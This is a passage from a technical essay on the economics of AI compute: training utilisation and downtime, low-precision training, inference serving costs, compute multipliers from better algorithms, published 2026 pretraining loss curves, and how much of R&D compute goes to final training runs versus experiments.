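The usual measure is model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines in effect as:

utilisation = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

FLOP per token is about six times the number of parameters in use, as in the previous section, plus a term for attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones. The attention term grows as texts get longer.

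A training run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, takes about 29 days and 69 million chip-hours at 40 percent utilisation. At 50 percent, it takes about 23 days and 56 million chip-hours, which saves about $28 million at $2 per chip-hour. To save the same six days at 40 percent utilisation, a laboratory would need another 25,000 chips.

Published utilisation figures can be wrong because they rely on a formula in the training software to count operations, and that formula can contain errors. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a 2026 study of monitoring across many training jobs, compared reported utilisation with readings from counters in the chips. One job reported 24.5 percent, but the counters showed 15.6 percent. The training software, Megatron-LM, had counted every layer as if it were of the most common type. The advertised peak speed can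 also mislead. Nvidia advertises 360 × 10^15 FLOP/s for a rack of 72 GB200s, but *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) notes that this figure is for matrices with zeros in a particular pattern. For ordinary matrices the speed is half that, or 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip.

Comparing utilisation across different chips can be misleading. Meta reached 38 to 43 percent when it trained Llama 3.1 on H100s, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). Reflection, an American developer of open-weight models, reported 21 percent on GB300s in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Each of Reflection's chips still did slightly more useful work, because 21 percent of a GB300's peak is 4.7 × 10^14 useful operations per second, while 38 to 43 percent of an H100's is 3.8 to 4.3 × 10^14. Beam is also a sparse model, which uses only 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters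 on any one token, and such models move more data for each operation. Useful operations per dollar is a better measure for whoever pays for the computation.

### Where the rest goes

Much of the loss comes from moving data. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so chips must keep exchanging parameters, intermediate results and adjustments. Each chip in Reflection's racks can send about 900 gigabytes a second to chips in the same rack, but only about 50 to chips in other racks. Reflection therefore split the work so that the heaviest exchanges stayed inside a rack. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, placing a job on random machines in a 512-chip cluster, without regard to how they are connected, can make it two to three times slower.

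Well-written software hides the time spent on data transfers by computing during them, but this can fail for obscure reasons. At Reflection, one kernel for a minor step in the neural network occupied so much of each chip that the programs handling transfers couldn't run alongside it. Replacing it with one from Nvidia's library cut the time per training step by 10 percent.

Chips also wait for each other, because the whole cluster has to finish one step before it starts the next. The Python programs that control training stop now and then to clear unused memory. One pause is trivial, but when thousands of programs pause at different times, one is nearly always holding up the rest. Reflection turned off automatic clearing and made every machine clear its memory at the same time, once every 50 steps.

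Long texts lower utilisation further. In a later stage of training, Beam's utilisation fell to 13.7 percent with texts of up to 32,000 tokens and to 7.7 percent with texts of up to 512,000. Part of that fall is probably a measurement artefact, because Reflection's count of operations leaves out attention, which requires far more computation on long texts.

Failures also lower utilisation. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 H100s, or one every three hours, most of them due to faulty hardware. Reflection's pretraining run used 6,144 chips for 21.9 days and had to recover 103 times. A typical recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach the first new training step, and then another 50 minutes to return to 95 percent of normal utilisation. In 19 cases the run crashed again before reaching that level. These slow restarts lowered average utilisation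 from 21 to 18 percent.

A crash also destroys whatever the run has done since it last saved its state. Saving more often reduces this loss but takes time itself. If each save stops the run for s minutes, failures come every M minutes on average, and the team saves every T minutes, the share of time lost is about

s/T + T/(2M)

which is smallest when T = √(2sM). With a failure every 4.7 hours, as in Reflection's run, and saves of one minute, the team should save every 24 minutes and will lose about 8 percent of its time. If it can cut the pause to five seconds, by copying the model into spare memory and writing it to disk in the background, the best interval is 7 minutes and the loss is about 2.4 percent.

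Reflection defines goodput as the share of elapsed time spent on steps that end up in the finished model. It was 77 percent over the whole run, including 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for other purposes. For the last fifth of the steps, Reflection relaunched the run with all the fixes it had collected, and goodput rose from 73 to 92 percent. Multiplying average utilisation by goodput shows that the run got about 14 percent of the computation its chips could nominally have done in 21.9 days.

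Failures interrupt training more often as clusters grow. Llama 3 had one unexpected interruption for roughly every 50,000 chip-hours, and Beam had one recovery for every 29,000. At those rates, a run on 100,000 chips would stop every 17 to 30 minutes, and a team that restarted the whole job each time would make little progress. Predicting failures offers only limited help, because *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of pretraining on 504 chips, found that the machines' readings gave no warning of many failures. The largest runs therefore need software that can remove a faulty machine and continue training.

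Some chips sit idle between jobs or while held in reserve. Reflection gave its main run 64 of the 72 chips in each rack and kept the other eight as spares. It ran lower-priority jobs on the spares, and its scheduling software could move those jobs aside when the main run needed a replacement chip. A laboratory with many small jobs can put idle chips to use far more easily than one with a single large job.

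### Fewer bits per number

Most training now stores numbers in 16 bits or fewer. Halving the bits halves the memory and the data a chip has to move, and on an H100 it doubles the peak speed. It also reduces precision, because 16 bits can distinguish about 65,000 values, eight bits 256 and four bits only 16. Software compensates by giving each small block of numbers a shared scale, so that the few available values cover the range of that block.

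The speed-up in practice is smaller than the doubling on the specification sheet. *LLMQ* (2025), a study of training on consumer graphics chips, found that moving from 16 to 8 bits made training about 50 percent faster for sufficiently large models, with a smaller gain for small ones. A 50 percent gain is roughly what one would expect if matrix multiplication takes two thirds of the training time, because doubling its speed then cuts the total time by a third.

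Too little precision can make a run unstable, or worsen the model in ways that show up only after weeks of training. *From Detection to Recovery* lists numerical problems and many defects in Nvidia's 8-bit software among the risks. But DeepSeek trained its V3 model mostly in 8 bits in 2024, and the Solar Open project later used a mixture of 8 and 16 bits on the same cluster that the 504-chip study describes. Reflection was more cautious with Beam, keeping most of the training in 16 bits, using 32 for the steps most sensitive to rounding, and reserving the 8-bit and 4-bit formats for serving. Serving in 4 bits also reduces quality somewhat, according to Ibarra and colleagues.

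Low-precision formats also make utilisation harder to interpret. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* calculates utilisation by dividing the useful work of a 4-bit run by the chip's 16-bit peak. This measures speed fairly, but the result can exceed 100 percent.

### What the disclosed bills include

Training DeepSeek's V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours, according to the company's December 2024 report, on H800s (a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips). At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million, a figure that became famous when markets reacted to the company's next model. DeepSeek said in the report that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excludes staff and data, and the rental price is not what the company paid for its chips. If final runs made up the same share of R&D compute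 spending at DeepSeek as at MiniMax and Zhipu, 12 to 23 percent, its full R&D compute bill would have been about $25–45 million.

The stated figure can still be used to estimate efficiency. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Pretraining used 2.664 million GPU-hours, so each chip averaged 3.4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or 35 percent of the H800's 16-bit peak and 17 percent of its 8-bit peak. At the rental price DeepSeek assumed, a dollar would buy about 6 × 10^17 useful operations.

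*EngGPT2* (2026), the report on a smaller open model, uses the same accounting, with 250,000 chip-hours at €2 each for a total of €500,000. The team used A100s, which date from 2020, have a third of the H800's 16-bit speed and lack an 8-bit floating-point mode. At an average utilisation of 21 percent, each euro bought about 1.2 × 10^17 useful operations. DeepSeek got about five times as much computation for its money at almost the same hourly price.

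### Answering a request

When a customer sends a request, the model first processes the whole prompt at once, a phase called prefill. It then writes its answer one token at a time, a phase called decoding. In prefill, as in training, the chip reads each parameter from memory once and uses it on thousands of tokens, so arithmetic takes most of the time. In decoding, the chip has to read every parameter in use again for each new token, so it spends most of the time reading from memory.

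An H100 can do roughly 2 × 10^15 operations a second and read roughly 3 × 10^12 bytes a second. Suppose it serves one customer with a dense model that has 30 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each. For each token, reading the parameters takes 10 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.03 milliseconds, so more than 99 percent of the chip's arithmetic capacity is unused. The chip generates 100 tokens a second, and if it rents for $2 an hour, a million tokens cost $5.56.

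Batching fixes most of this problem. If the chip generates the next token for 100 customers together, it still reads the parameters only once, and in this simple model the cost falls to under 6 cents per million tokens with no loss of speed. Beyond about 330 customers, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and larger batches no longer reduce the cost per token.

Memory usually sets a tighter limit on how many conversations a chip can serve at once. The chip stores intermediate results for each earlier token in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the entire conversation again at every step. If the model has 64 layers and stores 2,048 one-byte numbers per token in each, the cache takes 131 kilobytes per token, or 13 gigabytes for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the model's parameters fill 30 of them, which leaves room for three such conversations,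 far fewer than a hundred. This is why long conversations are expensive to serve and why designers work hard to shrink the cache.

A cache can also save work between requests. An AI agent sends nearly the same text with each request, adding a little each time, so a provider that has kept the cache needs to process only the addition. This works only if the new request reaches a machine that holds the cache.

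Speculative decoding puts idle arithmetic to use in another way. A small, fast draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model then checks all the guesses in one pass, which takes about as long as writing a single token. It keeps the guesses up to the first wrong one and supplies the correct token itself. If the draft model is right with probability a on each token and guesses k tokens at a time, each pass yields on average

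(1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

tokens. With a = 0.8 and k = 4, that is about 3.4 tokens per pass. With the right acceptance rule, the answers have the same quality as before. Beam comes with a draft model of 1.93 billion parameters for this purpose. The gain shrinks when batches are large, because the chip then has little arithmetic to spare.

Providers can also put the two phases on separate machines, so that a long new prompt doesn't interrupt answers already under way. The advanced software that gave the GB300 rack its advantage over the TPU works this way. Google has used the technique internally for years, but as of September 2026 external TPU customers still lacked a fully optimised version.

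In real systems, customers who want faster answers have to pay for smaller batches. In tests by Ibarra and colleagues, raising the speed for each user from 20 to 100 tokens per second increased the cost per million tokens about fivefold on the TPU, from $0.036 to $0.181, and about fourfold on the B200, from $0.054 to $0.222. According to Patel, this trade-off is why Anthropic charges much more for the fast mode of its coding tool.

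All these costs are calculated for busy machines. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published in September 2026 by a company that sells price data, puts the cost of serving open models on rented chips at $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens at full use. A provider whose chips are busy a third of the time pays three times as much per token. A large laboratory with customers in every time zone and research jobs to run in quiet hours can keep its chips busier, which lowers its cost per token even without better software.

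### Reinforcement learning as a serving problem

In reinforcement learning, a model generates its attempts at tasks by decoding. Reflection used about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks and generated over 100 million attempts. About 80 to 84 percent of the chips were generating text, or 3.9 to 5.4 for each chip that updated the model. At 80 percent, doubling the speed of generation would let a laboratory do the same training with 40 percent fewer chips, while doubling the speed of the updates would save only 10 percent.

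Batching, caching and low-precision formats carry over from serving customers to generating attempts for training. No customer is waiting, so the laboratory can use large batches to keep costs low. Reflection kept each attempt on the same chip while the model used tools, so that its cache stayed available. But a few attempts take far longer than the rest, and chips that wait for them sit idle. Reflection let training continue with the finished attempts, which meant the model learned partly from text written by slightly older versions of itself.

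A problem specific to reinforcement learning is that the serving and training software round numbers differently, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for each token the model wrote. These differences can disrupt learning, so a laboratory can't simply use its cheapest serving set-up for training. Reflection used 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer to reduce the mismatch.

### What a rival can copy

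The techniques that save the most are public knowledge. Batching makes decoding tens of times cheaper, and any developer can get it, along with caching and speculative decoding, by installing free software such as vLLM or SGLang. Training software is nearly as open. For Beam, its first open-weight model, Reflection built its training program from Nvidia's Megatron-LM and took its attention and communication kernels from open projects.

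Reflection had to work out for itself how to keep its cluster running. It raised goodput from 73 to 92 percent by adjusting alarm thresholds, changing how often the run saved its state and detecting faulty hardware better. This gave it 26 percent more training from the same chips. The company has published a description of the work, but a rival with other chips, suppliers and faults will have to repeat much of it, and would probably find engineers who have done it elsewhere more useful than the description.

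Designing the model, the software and the chip for one another is harder still to copy, since a rival would need the same chip. Patel claims that improving three layers together can give a hundredfold gain, compared with eightfold from improving them separately. His numbers are illustrative, not measured, and are surely too high as a general rule. DeepSeek's trouble on TPUs is better evidence that matching a model to its chip matters. It also shows that published designs spread unevenly, because rivals with Nvidia chips can use DeepSeek's immediately, unlike those with TPUs.

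In-house engineering of the kind Reflection disclosed yields gains of 10 or 25 percent at a time. Suppose several such gains combine to give a laboratory 1.5 times as much useful work per chip as its rival. Under the 2022 scaling law, its next model's reducible loss would be only about 6 percent lower. Its cost of serving customers would be a third lower for as long as the lead lasted.

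## Compute multipliers: methods that need less computation

Better chips and software let a laboratory do more operations for the same money. A better training method lets it reach the same result with fewer operations, and the compute multiplier measures the saving:

multiplier = compute the old method needs for a given loss ÷ compute the new method needs for the same loss

If an old method needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain pretraining loss and a new one needs 2.5 × 10^23, the new method's compute multiplier is 4. Researchers also call this the compute-equivalent gain. The number means little unless the reader knows which old method it is relative to and, often, the scale at which it was measured.

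### Shifting the curve or tilting it

On a graph of reducible loss against training compute, with both axes logarithmic, a scaling law of the form L − E ∝ C^(−γ) is a straight line that slopes down with steepness γ. The multiplier at a given loss is found from the horizontal gap between the old method's line and the new method's, since equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal ratios. A wider gap means a larger multiplier.

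Some methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, so on a log-log plot of loss against compute, their line is parallel to the old one and to the left of it. Other methods have a better exponent, so their line is steeper and the gap keeps widening as compute grows. The steeper line must cross the old one somewhere, and below that amount of compute the new method is worse.

Suppose the lines cross at compute C₀. For a run that would take the old method C, the multiplier is

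(C/C₀)^(1 − γ_old/γ_new)

With exponents of 0.15 and 0.18 and a crossing at 10^18 FLOP, the multiplier is about 3 at 10^21 FLOP and 10 at 10^24. At 10^15 FLOP it is about 0.3, so a researcher who tried the method only at that scale would find it needed about three times as much compute as the old one, and would probably drop it.

### Where multipliers come from

Sparse models save compute by using only some of their parameters on each token. In the usual design, called mixture of experts, each layer consists mostly of many separate blocks called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to a few of them. Reflection's Beam needs about a twenty-first of the compute per token of an equally large dense model. The compute multiplier is far smaller than 21, because a sparse model doesn't perform as well as a dense one with the same total number of parameters. In *On the Origin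 of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reviewed published comparisons and estimated the multiplier at about 2. Sparse designs can also lower chip utilisation, and a fall from 35 to 28 percent would turn a twofold saving in compute into a 1.6-fold saving in chip-hours.

Changes to attention matter mostly for long texts. In a Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, attention compares each token with every earlier one. In a network shaped like GPT-3, these comparisons take about 1 percent of the arithmetic on texts of 2,000 tokens and nearly half on texts of 128,000. In 2025, DeepSeek introduced a variant in which a scoring step that takes little compute picks 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one, and full attention is applied only to those. At 128,000 tokens, this removes about 98 percent of the full comparisons. It would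 save little in ordinary pretraining on short texts, but it saves a lot in serving and in reinforcement learning with long attempts. FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, reorders the same arithmetic so that the chip moves less data. This saves time but doesn't reduce the number of FLOP, so it counts towards utilisation.

An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors on each batch of text into adjustments of its parameters. Adam, long the standard choice, gives each parameter its own step size. Muon, which came out of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s, adjusts a whole matrix of parameters at once. Moonshot used a version of it for Kimi K2, and Zhipu used it for GLM-4.5. Moonshot reported that Muon needed about half as much compute as Adam. In 2025, Stanford researchers tuned Adam more carefully and found that the best optimisers of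 Muon's type were 1.4 times as fast as Adam on models of 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. These results suggest that a multiplier can shrink with scale as well as grow, and that comparison with a badly tuned old method can exaggerate a new one's advantage.

Data selection works because models learn very little from much of the web. In 2024 the DataComp-LM project trained a small classifier to recognise text resembling good instructions and explanations, and kept roughly the top-scoring tenth of pages. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the project claimed a tenfold gain in efficiency for the resulting dataset, though most older web datasets in the same comparison were within a factor of three of one another. Loss can't be used to compare models trained on different data, so these comparisons rely on test scores and are less exact than comparisons of optimisers.

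Laboratories can also use models to generate training text. For Kimi K2, Moonshot had a model rewrite passages rich in facts. Training once on ten rewrites gave a score of 28.9 percent on a test of factual questions, compared with 23.8 percent for training ten times on the original passages, at about the same training compute. The multiplier excludes the compute used for rewriting, which counts as research compute and can be large. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations per parameter as training on it, so if the rewriting model is three times the size of the model being trained, rewriting takes about as many operations as training, usually at lower utilisation. The laboratory can spread this compute over several models by training them on the same text.

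### From 22,000-fold to less than a hundredfold

Most estimates of overall progress start from published results. In a 2024 study, Ho and colleagues collected results from hundreds of language models and fitted a scaling law in which methods improve steadily over time. They estimated that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. But newer models also used far more compute, so it is hard to separate the effects of time and scale with a statistical fit. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 critique in which Whitfill argues that correcting for this may lower the estimate about tenfold.

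Gundlach's team at MIT tried to account for the 22,000 by measuring the contributions of individual components. They began with ablations, experiments in which researchers remove or replace one component and retrain the model. Starting from a small modern Transformer, they replaced its components with older versions one at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss. Changing the learning-rate schedule made almost no difference. Newer activation functions (the simple non-linear steps between matrix multiplications) and newer ways of encoding word order helped a little. Changes to normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, and to the optimiser helped more, but each had a multiplier below 2.

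The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, gave a predicted total multiplier of 21.7. When the team compared the full modern model with the LSTM directly, they measured 7.9. Some components probably solve the same problem, so a model that has one of them gains less from another. Laboratories should therefore expect their researchers' separate discoveries to give a smaller combined gain than the individual results predict. On a logarithmic scale, the real gain here was about two thirds of the predicted one. At that ratio, ten improvements that each gave a multiplier of 1.3 when tested alone would together give about 6 instead of 14.

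The team used estimates from other studies for improvements it couldn't easily test: about 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for data and 1.6 for tokenizers, which split text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives about 76. Ho's figure is still about 290 times larger.

### Gains that grow with scale

The ablations used very little compute (the modern model reached the chosen loss with about 10^15 FLOP), so Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the multipliers grew with scale. They trained the modern Transformer, a "retro" Transformer with older versions of four components, and an LSTM at a range of sizes, tuning the learning rate for each. The Transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs about 1.6 to 20.5 million.

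The lines for the modern and retro Transformers were nearly parallel. All the Transformer improvements the team tested shifted the curve without noticeably tilting it, as did replacing SGD, an older and simpler optimiser, with Adam. The LSTM's line was clearly less steep. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. At the compute levels of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, the multiplier was about 77.

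A likely reason is that an LSTM reads text one token at a time and must compress everything it has read into a fixed-size memory, while a Transformer can access any earlier token directly. Kaplan and colleagues had already found in 2020 that LSTMs stopped benefiting from extra context after about 100 tokens.

Extending the lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the team took as typical of notable models in 2023, gave a total multiplier of 3,360 over the LSTM:

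| Change | Multiplier | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to an early Transformer, scaled by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6 | 12% |

(The shares in the last two rows follow from the multipliers.) Better data, better tokenizers and many small improvements might fill the remaining gap between 3,360 and 22,000, which is only a factor of 6.5.

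The figure of 352 depends on a long extrapolation. Training a model of 29 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 10^17 FLOP, and the team extended their lines to roughly 100,000 times that amount. When they varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent either way, the two changes that depend on scale still made up most of the gain. But researchers have spent years learning to tune large Transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, and better settings might make the LSTM's line steeper. The figure for Chinchilla's rule also assumes that developers had been following Kaplan's, which is uncertain for many models.

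Even if 352 is badly off, the experiments are good evidence that the gains from better methods can't be summed up in a single number that grows every year. Compute budgets for notable models grew about fourfold a year, so a method discovered in 2017 would look better each year as developers used it at larger scales, even if nobody improved it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at a constant 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have become only about 20 times as efficient, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give for hardware over ten years.

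The choice of reference method can even determine whether a developer appears to make any progress. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer with more compute each year. The developer's multiplier grows about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM but stays at 2 when measured against a dense Transformer. Both measurements are correct, but only the comparison with the dense Transformer shows that the developer's methods have stopped improving. A claim that algorithms improve threefold a year is hard to use without knowing the reference method and the scale.

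The study also ends in 2023 and covers only pretraining. It cites an estimate by Ho and Berg that the later move to reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Part of that gain comes from using much more compute for each answer.

### The loss curves of 2026

Laboratories treat the losses of their best models as trade secrets, so outside researchers have to use small or old models. But in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed that developers use such figures in shared safety standards. Perplexity, e^L, expresses the loss L as a number of equally likely tokens.

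OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on the same text from its own codebase, which was kept out of training. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91 and GPT-6.2 Astra's was 0.761. These losses are equivalent to choosing each token from about 2.5 and 2.1 equally likely options, respectively. An unreleased model from November reached 0.732.

Nearly all the improvement came in 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models, placing the break where the fit was best. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. METR's range for the speed-up is about 4 to 10 times, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on both companies' figures.

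Anthropic replied in December with its own curve, drawn up by Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now the company's chief science officer. Loss falls from 0.313 for Claude 1 (March 2023) to 0.250 for Mythos Preview (April 2026) and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest released model. Unreleased models reached 0.238 in August, 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November. Loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the November model, roughly twice as fast. This comparison somewhat overstates the speedup, because released models appear on the graph only after a delay that internal models don't have.

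Anthropic's lower losses don't mean that its models predict text better than OpenAI's, because loss depends on the text being predicted, and OpenAI used its private code. Loss also depends on the unit. A loss of 0.9 per token, on text with 3.6 characters per token, equals 0.25 per character, so a laboratory whose tokenizer cuts text into longer pieces will have a higher loss per token even if its model is just as good. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warned that changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, or adding training goals, can worsen the loss without harming the finished model. Comparing points on one company's curve is safer, but a change in the training recipe can distort that comparison too.

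It is harder still to turn a fall in loss into a multiplier. With the 2022 exponent of 0.154, the effective compute needed to take OpenAI's loss from 0.91 to 0.761 depends heavily on the irreducible loss, which has to be guessed:

| Assumed irreducible loss | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6-fold |
| 0.5 | 19-fold |
| 0.6 | 70-fold |

The exponent for OpenAI's code may also be different. Meanwhile, raw training compute was growing. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, published by Our World in Data, is 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, the highest for any model and about 45 times its estimate for GPT-4, though pretraining compute alone may have grown less. Extra compute could explain the whole fall in loss if the irreducible loss is 0.5, but OpenAI must also have found better methods if it is 0.6. The curve alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from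 methods.

### What might explain the acceleration

OpenAI's fix for a pretraining problem may account for much of the break in its curve. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it could train larger models again, it had two years of research to apply and a great deal of unused compute. gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. That date is very close to METR's break.

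OpenAI's curve fits this account. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If OpenAI was catching up in 2026, the average over the whole period, about 0.04 a year, is a better guide to its future pace than METR's second line. But Anthropic's curve also steepened in 2026, and OpenAI's troubles can't explain that. Most plausibly, both companies really did accelerate, and OpenAI was also catching up.

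Better data may be part of that acceleration. Gundlach and colleagues cite a September 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast piece titled *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. AI systems may also be starting to improve training methods. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks a similar burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. This forecast doesn't show that AI produced the improvements of 2026.

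Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies AI scaling, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of how the company measured loss. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admitted its held-out text was small. A small sample could misrepresent the models' general ability, but it is less likely to create a sharp break by chance, since every model had to predict the same text.

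The tokenizer is another possible source of error. With GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to one with about twice the vocabulary, and thezvi mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this. Longer tokens would raise the loss per token, hiding some real progress in 2024 and making the curve look too flat. But the switch came almost two years before the break, so it can't have caused the steep fall in 2026. An artefact could explain that fall only if the measurement had changed again.

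Capability scores give another reason for caution about the sevenfold figure. Anthropic tracks capability with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. These are some of the figures that 机器之心 took from the companies' charts (losses are comparable only within a company):

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
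| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's November model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o3 are almost equal in loss and 22 points apart in capability, mostly because of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 and scores 12 points lower. Reinforcement learning comes after the point at which a laboratory measures pretraining loss, so a better method for that stage can have a large multiplier and leave the loss curve flat. (Anthropic tested the Claude models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's in their public one, so small differences between the companies mean little.)

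The capability index also accelerated much less in 2026 than OpenAI's loss did. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises METR's tentative explanation, which is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Capability tests reward this skill because they let a model write a long answer, whereas loss depends only on predicting the next token. METR says it reviewed its note on this less thoroughly than its usual research. Whatever the reason, customers saw a smaller acceleration than the loss curve would suggest.

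### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

On the day Anthropic published its curve, its co-founder Sam McCandlish, who had worked with Kaplan on the 2020 scaling laws, said that people often overestimate how much compute the company's models take. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, and many took considerably less. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-6 Astra took more than 9 × 10^26 FLOP. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though the company has no access to their figures.

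In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, backslashN (2026) notes that the statement covers each model's whole training, so it includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. But "most" allows exceptions, which could be the largest models. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates model sizes from public information, thinks the Mythos and Fable models probably took more than 10^26 FLOP, and perhaps Opus 5.5 did too. If so, the models below that threshold would mainly be cheaper ones, though they could still have been the best available at some tasks or prices when they came out.

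A model's compute total can also leave out computation that helped to make it. If a laboratory trains a large model and distils a smaller one from it, the smaller model's total may not include the larger model's training. Failed runs, experiments and synthetic data generation are also counted separately. Moving work from the training run to data preparation therefore makes the run look more efficient, even if the laboratory uses as much compute overall as before.

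Nesov guesses that the new methods of 2026 have a combined multiplier of about 3. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, as he assumes, a developer with those methods could now train an equally good model with about 10^26. Both numbers are guesses, but they illustrate a problem for laws that use 10^26 FLOP as a threshold, because new methods can bring the compute needed for an equally good model below a fixed threshold within a year.

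According to 机器之心, Kaplan (2026) argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithms have improved so fast that total training compute is now a much worse guide to a model's capability than its pretraining loss. If AI research keeps becoming more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP on one training run. Kaplan adds that compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need enormous amounts of it.

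A developer that stays at 10^26 FLOP can keep up with rivals that use more compute, but only if its methods are much better than theirs. If everyone's methods improve threefold a year and the rivals' training runs also grow fivefold a year, as frontier runs have done since 2020, then after two years the rivals will have 225 times the effective compute they started with, and the developer will have 9 times. To keep up, its methods would have to improve fifteenfold a year. Reinforcement learning could close part of the gap, as o3's lead over GPT-4.5 suggests, but the compute it uses also counts towards the 10^26 FLOP.

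Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 came from methods whose multipliers grew with compute. A developer that keeps its training runs at a fixed size gives up that growth. It may also fail to discover such methods, since they can look mediocre or even harmful in small experiments. Finding them takes test runs at several scales, including some large ones, and most of those runs will never lead to a product.

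## Research compute: experiments that find better methods

Laboratories find better methods mainly by experiment, which helps explain why final training runs take so little of their R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu put the share at about 10 percent for OpenAI, 12 percent for Zhipu and 23 percent for MiniMax, dividing the estimated cost of final runs by reported R&D compute spending. MiniMax and Zhipu disclosed their spending when they went public, and OpenAI's total comes from press reports. The companies don't say what their final runs cost, so Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP used to train the released models, converted it to chip-hours at an assumed utilisation and priced the hours. If the real utilisation was half what they assumed, the final runs cost twice as much as they estimated. For final runs to make up half of the spending, they would have to cost 5 times the estimate at OpenAI,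 4 times at Zhipu and 2.2 times at MiniMax. Errors that large are hard to believe for OpenAI and Zhipu. For MiniMax, the error would have to be almost as large as the gap between the lowest and highest utilisation assumed for pretraining, 15 and 35 percent.

The remainder includes experiments and other uses of research compute, such as synthetic data. Still, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on research than on final runs, even though they can copy ideas from other laboratories. Evidently, a developer that reads about a method still has to work to get it to function.

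### What experiments buy

A laboratory can't afford to test every idea at full size, so it tests many ideas cheaply and only the best ones expensively. Here is an invented programme, priced at $2 per chip-hour on chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s and 35 percent utilisation:

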